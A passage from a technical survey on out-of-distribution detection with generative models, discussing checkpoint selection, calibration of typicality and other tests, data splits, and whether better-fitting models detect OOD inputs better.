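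### Flows trained on pixels

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* plotted the mean bits per dimension of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while a pixel-level Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The two curves never crossed, so no stopping time in that run would have put the averages in the right order. The difference between them stayed roughly constant.

The same paper offers a theoretical reason for this. Suppose that ID and OOD images have the same mean pixel values, which is nearly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

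E_Q[log p_θ(x)] − E_P[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ at the mean, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The researchers worked this out for a version of Glow whose determinant term is the same for every input. In that version, the curvature that enters the formula is zero or negative for any setting of the parameters. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels, so the right-hand side is zero or positive. Further training can change the size of the reversal but not its sign.

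The researchers call the expansion crude, and their result on the sign does not cover the standard Glow in their training plot. The plot also shows means, and the AUROC can change while the difference in means stays constant. If the reversal stayed at 1.075 bits per dimension while the standard deviation of both sets fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the AUROC would drop from 0.22 to 0.06.

Montazeran and Köthe trained a pixel-level Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured its AUROC at different epochs, using GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, as the OOD data. The likelihood detector scored 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 at the end of training, which lasted 250 epochs in their experiments. They computed their other AUROCs on 1,000 images from each dataset. If they did the same here, the standard error near chance is about 0.013, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop of 0.081. Detection can therefore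 get worse with training in pixel models too, so the difference between features and pixels cannot fully explain why Cook and colleagues' result differs from the 2018 one.

The AUROC is also most sensitive to a relative shift between the ID and OOD means when it starts near chance. With a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, a shift of 0.05 bits changes the AUROC by about 0.028 near chance, but by only 0.009 at an AUROC of 0.064. For this Glow, traffic signs start near chance and house numbers start far below it, so the same shift during training would be much easier to see with traffic signs.

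### Models that need longer training

Järve and colleagues also worked with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 features, but they used a diffusion model instead of a flow, and longer training helped. In their plots of the log-likelihoods, the ID and OOD distributions were inseparable at epoch 59 but had visibly moved apart by epoch 1,999. A second score from the same model uses only the density of the input after it is mapped to the noise end of the diffusion process. This score had already begun to separate the OOD data at epoch 59. The researchers attribute this to diffusion models' tendency to learn the noisier levels first. The full likelihood adds up contributions from every noise level, so at an early checkpoint it includes levels that the model has barely learned. Comparing the two scores at epoch 59 would have made the full likelihood look useless.

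These plots cover only two points in training, and the AUROC may have peaked between them. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) compares more checkpoints, at 100, 200, 250, 300 and 500 epochs, for a diffusion model trained on 1,000 solutions of a wave equation. The paper uses the model's likelihood to flag when another network's prediction is likely to be wrong. The median log-likelihood of the training distribution stayed near zero for about 150 epochs, rose until about epoch 400 and then levelled off together with the validation loss. Over the same period, low likelihood became a better sign of a large prediction error. The plots for epochs 400 and 500 are almost identical, so stopping anywhere on that plateau would have made little difference.

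*Flow Mismatching* (2026) tested checkpoints from epoch 100 to epoch 2,000 on MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial products with and without defects. Detection improved quickly at first and then levelled off, with no sustained decline. These results are weaker evidence about likelihood detectors because the paper's score does not use the likelihood. It measures discrepancies in the velocities that a flow-matching model predicts.

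| Work | Model and data | Checkpoints | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Glow, classifier features | Epochs 0 and 999 | AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.844 |
| Montazeran and Köthe | Glow, pixels | Epoch 50 and end of training | AUROC fell from 0.631 to 0.550 |
| *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* | Glow, pixels | Throughout 100,000 steps | Difference in mean NLL stayed roughly constant |
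| Järve and colleagues | Diffusion, classifier features | Epochs 59 and 1,999 | ID and OOD likelihoods became separable |
| *Towards a Certificate of Trust* | Diffusion, wave equation | Epochs 100 to 500 | Likelihood tracked prediction error better, then levelled off |

Both declines in the table come from Glow and both improvements from diffusion models. The model family may not be the cause, because these experiments also differ in data, learning rate and outcome. Their epoch counts aren't comparable either. The 500 epochs of the wave-equation model amount to about 8,000 gradient steps, while the 2018 Glow took 100,000 steps in about 64 epochs. Isolating the effect of model family would require training a flow and a diffusion model on the same features and following the AUROC of both, which no experiment here does.

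Anyone using a detector that works on classifier features also has to choose how long to train the classifier. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs and tested detection methods that use them. Accuracy kept improving, but the AUROC for SVHN seemed to drop beyond 200 epochs. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers and compared checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. Longer training hurt detection for every combination of method and model except one. In that exception, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance overtook the paper's own method at checkpoints later than 10,000 steps, so testing only one checkpoint would have given a ranking that held for only part of training. Neither paper involves a generative model, but changes in the classifier's features would also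 affect a flow trained on them.

### When memorization begins

A checkpoint with the lowest held-out NLL can have memorized some training images and can also have a generalization gap. Van den Burg and Williams tracked the 95th and 99.9th percentiles of their memorization score while training a VAE on MNIST. At the higher of two learning rates, both percentiles were already large before any gap appeared between the average training and test losses, and they then rose more slowly. When the gap opened, the test loss had not yet begun to rise.

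Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 grey-scale celebrity photographs to study the effect of dataset size. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The models produced good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images n. Memorized images appeared only after about 300 × n steps, which works out to roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and about ten million for 32,768. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

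The training and test losses were nearly identical at first. The test loss later began to rise while the training loss kept falling, and the time before this happened also grew in proportion to n. Repetition of the images does not explain the delay, because it still grew with n when every update used the whole training set, so that all the models had processed each image equally often at any given step.

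The two studies seem to disagree about the order of events. In the VAE, high memorization scores appeared before the gap in average losses, while in the diffusion models the gap appeared before the memorized images. This is probably because the studies measure different things. An image's log-probability can depend heavily on whether the image was in the training set long before the model generates near-copies of it. Likelihood detectors rely on log-probability, so the absence of copied images is weak evidence that training and held-out images will score alike.

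Neither study measured OOD detection, but both are relevant to comparisons that train every model for the same number of steps. After 500,000 steps, a diffusion model like Bonnaire and colleagues' would be well into memorization with 1,000 training images but far from it with 32,768. The number of steps before memorization depends on their optimizer and networks, so it doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10 or to flows.

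### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

The simplest rule is to train every model for a fixed budget. The 2018 Glow model was trained for 100,000 steps, and Järve and colleagues trained all their models for 2,000 epochs. If researchers set the budget in advance, the choice uses no OOD data and anyone can repeat it. But the same budget can leave one model underfitted and another overfitted, and comparing them then confounds differences between the detectors with differences in how far training has progressed. Choosing the budget after seeing OOD scores is a different rule, even if every model gets the same budget.

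Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out NLL adapts the training length to each model and still uses only ID data. Bomatter and colleagues used this rule for their flow-matching model. The rule does not maximise the AUROC, and Cook and colleagues' result shows that the AUROC can be considerably lower than at the best checkpoint. But in real use the OOD data are unknown, so a detector is of limited use if it works well only at a checkpoint that no ID measurement can identify. The validation images used to select the checkpoint should not also supply the ID scores for the final AUROC, because the selection slightly favours them.

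A third option is to choose the checkpoint with the best AUROC on separate OOD validation data. This is legitimate if the researchers disclose it and give every method the same access, but it changes the task, because the detector then depends on examples of what it should reject. Access to these examples can change how methods rank. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* cites a 2018 comparison by Škvára and colleagues in which VAEs and generative adversarial networks beat a nearest-neighbour method only when their settings were chosen using known outliers.

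The best checkpoint for one OOD set may also be a bad one for another. The main results of Montazeran and Köthe illustrate this, although they use a different score from the likelihood. It measures how strongly an image would change the parameters in each layer of the model (the size of the gradient), and flags images for which these sizes are unusual. For single images and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were these:

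| OOD data | Epoch 100 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CelebA | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| GTSRB | 0.719 | 0.680 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.679 | 0.653 |

A researcher who validated on SVHN, CelebA or GTSRB would choose epoch 100 and lose 0.111 on ImageNet32. One who validated on ImageNet32 would choose the final model, which is worse on the other three sets.

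The paper claims that partly trained models mostly match or beat fully trained ones. In tests on single images, the early checkpoint has the higher AUROC in 16 of the 20 pairs of colour datasets, but in seven of those the lead is less than 0.005. The epoch used as the early checkpoint also differs between ID datasets and between tests on one image and tests on five. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, it is epoch 100 for one image and epoch 50 for five. The researchers considered ten early checkpoints and describe no separate OOD data for choosing among them, so they probably used the test results. The evidence that early checkpoints can be better is sound for some pairs, but the size of the advantage is likely to be inflated.

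Choosing the checkpoint with the best AUROC on the test OOD data is invalid because the selection uses the test labels, so the resulting score does not estimate performance on unseen OOD data. If researchers also choose a checkpoint separately for each OOD set, the reported numbers no longer describe a single detector. In the table above, taking the better checkpoint for each set gives an average of 0.706, which neither checkpoint achieves.

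This rule also distorts rankings, because it favours detectors whose scores fluctuate more. *No True State-of-the-Art?* found that AUROC varied much more than accuracy between three networks trained in the same way, so large fluctuations are realistic. Suppose two detectors are equally good on average, and each has ten checkpoints with independent random variation. If the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.02 for one detector and 0.005 for the other, picking the best checkpoint raises their scores by about 0.031 and 0.008, so the less stable detector appears to lead by 0.023. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other. Researchers can still plot the AUROC for every checkpoint, as long as they don't use the plot to choose which checkpoint's score to report.

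## Choosing the in-distribution data and setting the threshold

Building and testing a detector requires ID data to fit the model, calibrate the score and measure detection performance. Calibration covers whatever turns the model's output into a decision, such as a reference value for the NLL, a density estimate over several statistics, or a threshold. Computing the AUROC of the plain likelihood requires no calibration, but a typicality test needs at least a reference value, and any detector used in practice needs a threshold.

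Using the same images for two of these purposes causes a different problem for each pair of purposes. Here, a false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags as OOD, which many papers call a false positive or a type I error.

| Purposes that share a split | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Fitting and measuring | The ID inputs look too familiar to the model, so the AUROC is too high |
| Fitting and calibrating | The threshold is too strict, so fresh ID inputs cause more false alarms than intended |
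| Calibrating and measuring | The measured false-alarm rate equals the target by construction |

The training-versus-test control measures the first problem. The second can be estimated from the Glow model whose mean NLL is 3.386 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 on held-out images, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold that flags the 1% of training images with the highest NLL would be 4.55 bits per dimension. It would flag about 1.5% of held-out images, a difference few users would notice.

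The third problem is often small. If a researcher sets the threshold at the 50th highest of 5,000 calibration scores, exactly 1% of the calibration images reach it, however good or bad the detector is. A new ID input exceeds the k-th highest of n calibration scores with probability k/(n + 1), which here is also 1.0%. That is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for any one set varies with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. With only 200 calibration images, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points, and a separate test set would matter more.

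The k/(n + 1) rule holds for any model and any score, provided that calibration images and fresh images are independent draws from the same distribution and the model treats them alike. Training images don't qualify because the model was fitted to them.

### The typicality test step by step

The typicality test uses both training and held-out images for calibration. Its starting point is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely come from where the density is highest. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation σ in each has its highest density at the mean, yet almost all its samples lie about 55σ away. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore judge a batch of M inputs x₁, …, x_M by how close its average NLL is to the model's entropy, which is the average NLL of the model's own samples. The test statistic is

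ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p_θ(x_m) − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is an estimate of the entropy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute Ĥ as the mean NLL of the training images.
2. Draw K batches of M images, with replacement, from a held-out ID set and compute ε̂ for each. This resampling is called the bootstrap.
3. Set the threshold at the 99% quantile of the K values.
4. Flag a new batch as OOD if its ε̂ exceeds the threshold.

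The natural way to estimate a model's entropy is to average the NLLs of samples drawn from it. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and found that training images worked at least as well as model samples in all but one of the settings they compared. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, the test flagged every batch of 25 when it used training images as the reference and none when it used model samples.

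They use held-out images in the second step because the model may overfit its training set. If it does, the average NLLs of bootstrap batches of training images would centre on Ĥ, while those of fresh ID batches would centre on a higher value. The held-out batches show the same increase, so the threshold allows for it.

The held-out images came from the dataset's test split, which left the whole training split available for fitting. The researchers used 5,000 test images for calibration and another 5,000 to evaluate the detection test, then repeated this ten times with new random divisions. No image was used for both purposes within a repetition, so the false-alarm rates are fair estimates.

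### False-alarm rates with and without held-out data

Nalisnick and colleagues used a two-sample t-test as a baseline. It checks whether two sets of likelihoods have the same mean. Because it uses no validation data, they attribute any advantage of their own test to the bootstrap step. For batches of 25 and a target of 1%, the false-alarm rates were as follows:

| Model and ID data | Typicality test | t-test |
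|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2% |
| Glow, SVHN | 2% | 3% |
| Glow, ImageNet | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | 1% | 1% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | 5% | 2% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | 4% | 2% |

The difference in the CIFAR-10 row is in the expected direction, but it is tiny. Each repetition evaluated 200 batches, so 1% is two batches and 2% is four. In the last two rows, the t-test produced fewer false alarms even though it had no held-out data.

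The bootstrap adds noise to the threshold. The researchers used K = 50, so the 99% quantile depends on the one or two largest of 50 values. By the k/(n + 1) rule, a new batch exceeds even the largest of these about 2% of the time. The researchers report that a larger K made no marked difference, but 50 values are too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 2%. These results give little evidence that overfitting raised the false-alarm rate at this batch size. The two tests also detected OOD data about equally well. With the CIFAR-10 model and batches of two, the typicality test flagged 42% of SVHN batches and the t-test 44%.

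### Why the gap matters more for batches

The mean NLL of a batch varies less than the NLL of a single image. With a standard deviation of s for single images, independent batches of M have a standard deviation of s/√M, while the generalization gap G stays the same size. If both the reference and a 99% threshold come from training images, the false-alarm rate on fresh ID batches is

Φ(G√M/s − 2.576) + Φ(−G√M/s − 2.576).

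The table uses the CIFAR-10 gap of 0.078 bits and the assumed s of 0.5.

| Batch size | Standard deviation of batch mean | Gap in standard deviations | False-alarm rate (target 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.16 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.78 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.56 | 15.5% |
| 270 | 0.030 | 2.56 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 4.93 | 99% |

For single images, the gap between training and held-out images is small compared with the ordinary variation between images, so the threshold works almost as intended. The detector rejects about 4% of ID batches of 25 images and about half of ID batches of 270. The model and the gap are the same in every row. Averaging over a batch reduces the variation between images, which makes both OOD data and the difference between training and held-out images easier to detect.

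The gap also distorts batch AUROCs. With the plain likelihood, the training-versus-test control has an expected AUROC of 0.54 for single images, 0.71 for batches of 25 and 0.86 for batches of 100. A study that used training images as its ID data could therefore report a fairly high AUROC even if the two sets of batches came from random halves of one dataset.

These figures depend on the assumed spread. The t-test on CIFAR-10 had false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 2% for batches of 2, 10 and 25, while the formula gives 1.2%, 2.0% and 3.7%. A standard deviation of about 0.8 bits would lower the formula's rate for batches of 25 to 2%, and the batch size at which the detector rejects half of all ID batches would then be about 700 instead of 270. A smaller gap or chance could also explain why the observed rate for batches of 25 was below 3.7%.

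K, S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured false alarms at much larger batch sizes. Their models are probabilistic circuits, which combine simple distributions through sums and products so that many probabilities can be computed exactly. They trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and treated the other classes as OOD. Their own detector, the Hierarchical Likelihood Distance (HLD), compares a batch's average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit with the values expected under the model. The false-alarm rates below are averages over five tabular datasets, with a target rate of 5%.

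| Batch size | Typicality, batches sampled from the model | Typicality, held-out ID batches | HLD, held-out ID batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 75.3% | 17.8% |

On batches sampled from the model, the typicality test's false-alarm rate stays close to its target at every batch size. On real ID data, the rate starts at the target and rises steeply with batch size, as the formula predicts for a fixed difference in means. Here, though, that difference comes from using model samples as the typicality reference, so it reflects every mismatch between the model and the data, including misfit that training and held-out data share. K and colleagues attribute the rise to this mismatch, and their evidence is more about imperfect fit in general than about overfitting.

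The same experiment shows why detection rates should be reported with false-alarm rates. At a batch size of 1,000, the typicality test flagged 85.1% of OOD batches but also 75.3% of ID batches. The circuit's plain likelihood flagged 77.4% of OOD batches and 44.6% of ID batches. Typicality would rank above the likelihood on detection rate alone, but much of its lead could come from a greater tendency to flag batches of either kind.

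### A training reference with a held-out threshold

The typicality test avoids excess false alarms by taking its threshold from held-out data, but it is lopsided because its reference still comes from training images. For the same Glow and batches of 25, the threshold has to rise from 0.26 to 0.31 bits to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. The test then accepts batch means between 3.08 and 3.70 bits, while fresh ID batches centre on 3.46. An OOD batch with a low NLL therefore has to be further from the ID average than one with a high NLL to be flagged.

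The effect can be large for OOD sets that are moderately far from the ID data. The table gives the expected detection rates, at a 1% false-alarm rate, for two hypothetical OOD sets with the same spread as the ID data.

| Mean NLL of the OOD set | Training reference | Held-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 bits below held-out ID data | 19% | 66% |
| 0.30 bits above held-out ID data | 75% | 66% |

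SVHN's mean NLL is well below CIFAR-10's, so either reference detects nearly every batch of 25. The choice of reference matters for OOD sets that are only slightly simpler than the ID data. Poor model fit may also help explain why model samples worked so badly as a reference, since it can put their mean NLL far from that of real ID data. Nalisnick and colleagues mainly attribute the poor results to a wider spread of likelihoods when they used samples.

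One of their failures fits this account. For a Glow trained on CelebA, they computed ε̂ for whole datasets and found a lower value for the CIFAR images than for the CelebA test images, whose ε̂ is the size of the generalization gap. The average NLL of the CIFAR images was thus closer to the training average, so any threshold that rejected them would also reject the CelebA test images. Measuring ε̂ from the average NLL of held-out CelebA images would remove this obstacle, but the two likelihood distributions peaked at nearly the same value, so detection might still need very large batches.

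### The experiment behind the "negligible" difference

Some recent work also takes the reference from held-out data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* is a 2026 benchmark for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The benchmark calibrates the typicality test and DoSE on validation data.

The negligible difference from training data that the benchmark cites comes from an experiment by Bomatter and colleagues on images, with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10. They calibrated typicality, DoSE and their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), once on each split. SITN runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise and tests whether the result resembles Gaussian noise. The AUROCs were these:

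| Score | OOD data | Calibrated on training data | Calibrated on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| Typicality | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| DoSE | SVHN | 0.802 | 0.812 |
| DoSE | CelebA | 0.432 | 0.429 |
| SITN | SVHN | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| SITN | CelebA | 0.672 | 0.671 |

Five of the six differences are at most 0.010, and neither split has a consistent advantage. The largest difference, 0.013 for typicality on SVHN, has the sign that a lopsided test would produce. SVHN images have a low NLL under this model, so a training reference that is too low makes them look more typical. CelebA images have about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images, so a small shift in the reference should make little difference, which matches the results.

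A difference of 0.013 is negligible beside SITN's lead of more than 0.13 on SVHN, but it exceeds DoSE's lead over typicality, which is 0.012 when both use training data and 0.009 when both use validation data. If typicality used validation data and DoSE used training data, typicality would lead by 0.001. A comparison of these two scores therefore has to calibrate both on the same split.

The experiment also used no EEG data, on which a model may overfit to a different degree, and it tested single images, for which the gap matters least. It measured only AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so even identical AUROCs would not show that a threshold set on training data gives the right false-alarm rate. The EEG benchmark calibrates on validation data, which is safer, and its conclusions don't depend on the claim that the difference is negligible.

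### Controlling the false-alarm rate

Two methods from 2026 set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, and they treat misfit in opposite ways. HLD computes its threshold from the trained circuit alone, so users need no ID data after training. But the target rate applies to data that follow the model's distribution, and the rate on real ID data depends on how well the model fits them. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, HLD rejected 17.8% of batches of 1,000 held-out ID images, against a target of 5%. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, where a circuit has far more to model, it rejected 82.3%. K and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

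SITN uses held-out ID data instead. It computes two statistics, one for whether the values in the noise follow a normal distribution and one for whether they are independent. It converts each statistic to a quantile among ID calibration images and takes the larger of the two. Setting the threshold for this maximum at the 99% quantile would flag too many ID images, because either statistic could exceed it. If the statistics were independent, about 2% of ID images would be flagged. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the calibration set to find the quantiles of each statistic and the other half to find the threshold for the maximum.

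A poor model should not raise SITN's false-alarm rate, because its errors affect the calibration images and fresh ID images alike. A poor fit instead makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. The same is true of a likelihood or typicality score with a held-out threshold. Researchers can therefore compare detectors on badly fitted models at the same false-alarm rate, although the detection rates will still depend on fit.

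Bomatter and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the true rate can exceed the target α. With n calibration images, the false-alarm rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For a target of 1%, 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 16%. Getting it within one percentage point of the target would take roughly a million images. The actual rates were well below the limit, and on CIFAR-10 test images they followed the target closely. The proof mainly establishes that the error shrinks as the calibration set grows, so a user who needs to be sure of a particular rate should measure it on a separate ID set.

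In the EEG benchmark, SITN rejected 1.5% of ID test segments, against a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The benchmark also includes a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on ID data and fell to 67.5% when half the inputs were OOD recordings with the wrong sampling rate. When SITN filtered this mixture first, accuracy on the remaining inputs was 80.7%. The acceptance rates imply that SITN rejected more than 99% of the OOD segments.

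### Training images in plots and density estimates

Some papers still show likelihoods for training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) shows that likelihood fails by plotting the NLLs of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN training sets under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and reports an AUROC of 0.091. Training on the plotted CIFAR-10 images, but not the SVHN images, favors likelihood as a detector, so held-out images would probably show a reversal at least as strong. The same plot would be weak evidence that likelihood works, especially on a pair such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the paper's likelihood detector scored 0.521.

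Their own detector, DiffPath, also uses ID training images but mostly avoids the problem. It summarises how an image changes as a diffusion model turns it into noise, fits a density to these summaries over the ID training set, and flags inputs where that density is low. The main experiments use a single diffusion model, trained on ImageNet or CelebA, for every ID dataset. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the diffusion model has been trained on neither its training images nor its test images. Only the density estimate, which has at most six dimensions, is fitted to the training images.

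Heng and colleagues found that image resizing had a much larger effect. Their ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to this size blurs them, while shrinking CelebA photographs does not, so a detector can separate the two sets by blur alone. With this resizing, CIFAR-10 against CelebA gave an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the CelebA photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC was 0.502. The differences between training and validation data in Bomatter and colleagues' experiment were all far smaller, so a study of fit has to rule out differences in image processing first.

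### Duplicates and related samples across splits

Held-out data reveal overfitting only if they are new to the model, and Van den Burg and Williams warned of near-duplicates in common datasets. Suppose that a share f of the held-out images have a near-copy in the training split, and that the model fits these images as well as if it had trained on them. The measured generalization gap is then (1 − f) times the true gap. An f of 10% would barely affect a comparison of averages. A measured gap of 0.078 bits would correspond to a true gap of 0.087 bits, and the duplicates would lower the expected AUROC of the training-versus-test control from 0.549 to 0.544.

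The problem is more serious when almost every held-out sample closely resembles a training sample. An EEG recording yields many two-second segments, and segments from one person resemble each other. If a researcher assigned segments to splits at random, nearly every person would appear in every split. The model could learn features of individual people, and the held-out NLL would still be low. A threshold set on those held-out segments would then be too strict for new patients, and a test set split the same way would not reveal this.

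*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* avoids this by assigning each participant to a single split. It also creates its OOD data by altering the ID test segments, for example by filtering them or swapping channels. The ID and OOD inputs therefore come from the same people, none of whom were in the training data, so a detector can't separate the two sets by whether the model was trained on a participant.

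Related samples also make a calibration set less informative. The benchmark's larger dataset has more than 2,300 participants, and its validation split takes 10% of the training data. Its thresholds therefore depend on roughly two hundred people, however many segments they supply. Chance differences between the validation and test participants could explain a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1%.

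Batches are even more sensitive, because the bootstrap in the typicality test draws images independently, while a real batch may come from one patient or one camera. If the NLLs within a batch of 25 had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the batch mean would be 1.8 times as large as for independent images. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would then give about 16%, even with no generalization gap. Calibration batches must therefore match the batches the detector will receive in how they are drawn, for example by taking each one from a single held-out patient.

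## Whether a better-fitting model detects better

The evidence counts against the assumption that a model's fit on ID data largely determines how it treats OOD data, although very poor models do tend to detect poorly. This evidence comes both from researchers who blame the failures of likelihood-based detection on models that are wrong and from those who argue that even a perfect model can fail. If differences in fit can distort a comparison, researchers could train every model until it fits as well as possible or compare only models with the same held-out NLL, but both remedies rely on this assumption.

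### Detection failure as a modelling error

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, argue that we should expect reversals from a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true distribution with any parameters. In their example, the ID data form two clusters centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is a single Gaussian. Maximum likelihood gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0. ID data almost never occur there, because 0 is ten cluster standard deviations from either center.

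An OOD set clustered around 0 would get an AUROC close to 0. A mixture of two Gaussians would lower the held-out NLL by 1.6 nats (natural-log units of about 1.44 bits each) and raise the AUROC to almost 1, so in this example the better-fitting model also detects better.

Their experiments with batch normalization point the other way. This technique rescales a network's internal activations by their mean and variance. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images, and in evaluation mode they come from the training set as a whole. Song and colleagues scored test images in both modes with RealNVP, the flow that Glow extends. The parameters were the same each time. The results, in bits per dimension, were these:

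| Trained on | Images scored | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

The two modes fit ID data almost equally well but give very different likelihoods on OOD data. In training mode, both OOD sets score worse than the 8 bits they would get from a model that gives every colour level the same probability. Switching to training mode works only for batches, because an image's score then depends on the other images in its batch, and the batches here were entirely OOD. Still, the switch clearly shows that OOD likelihood can change greatly while ID fit barely worsens.

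Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also attribute these failures to the model. They consider two explanations for the high likelihood of SVHN house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model. The first, which underlies typicality tests, is that the true CIFAR-10 distribution gives house numbers a high density, but in a region so small that samples never land there. The second is that the true density of house numbers is zero and the model estimates it wrongly. They favour the second, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples, but they admit that this assumption can't be tested.

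A very small error can ruin detection, as in the earlier example of a model that reserved a thousandth of its probability for OOD data. The AUROC can even fall from 1 to 0. Suppose the ID data are a million equally likely images and the OOD data are 10,000 others. Moving 1% of a perfect model's probability from the ID images to the OOD images makes every OOD image slightly more likely than any ID image, but raises the ID NLL by only 0.01 nats per image. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on detection and raises the NLL by only 0.0001 nats per image.

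Even if errors in the model cause detection failures, a lower NLL will not necessarily fix them. Zhang and colleagues say that good samples and a high held-out likelihood are not sufficient for detection, because the errors that matter lie in regions where ID data almost never fall. Most improvements in NLL come from other regions.

They also show that a worse model can detect better when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. They argue that a density proportional to P(x)/Q(x) can detect better than a perfect model of P. To test this, they needed ID data with a known density, so they used samples from a Glow already trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a second Glow on 40,000 of those samples for 50 epochs and used CelebA photographs as the OOD data.

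| Model | Held-out ID NLL, bits per dimension | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First Glow (the true density) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Second Glow | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The second model had a higher NLL on both sets, but the increase was larger for CelebA. Its shortfall of 0.22 bits is twice that of the small Glow from 2018, yet it detected slightly better. The comparison covers one OOD set and one pair of models, chosen to show that such a case exists.

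### Equal fit with different OOD likelihoods

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that a flow's architecture affects OOD likelihoods more than the maximum-likelihood objective does. Their explanation starts from the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, x_b:

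x_b → (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)).

A neural network computes s and t. The layer adds the sum of the values in s to the log-likelihood, so training pushes s up. But a large s also magnifies x_b + t(x_a), and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalises large values. A large s therefore gives a net gain in likelihood only where −t(x_a) predicts x_b closely.

In the standard layout, x_a and x_b alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours. Copying works for any image with smooth areas, whether it shows a dog or a house number, and works best on simple images.

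Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that training likelihood alone places no limit on OOD likelihood. They start with any bounded density, a finite training set and a finite set of OOD images. They keep the density inside balls around the training images that are small enough to contain at most half of the probability, and move the rest of the probability into small balls around the OOD images. The new density is unchanged at every training image and can be as high as desired at every OOD image.

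The proof is limited evidence because the new density is zero at nearly every held-out ID image, which a check of the held-out NLL would reveal. The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers narrowed the network that computes s and t to pass information through only l values, so that it could no longer copy neighbouring pixels. The unmodified flow, trained on FashionMNIST, gave MNIST the higher likelihood, but this order reversed with l at 100, 50 or 10. As l decreased, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of FashionMNIST stayed the same. These results are shown as histograms, so a small change in ID fit could go unnoticed, but it could hardly explain the reversal. The same modification helped less on CelebA, where SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

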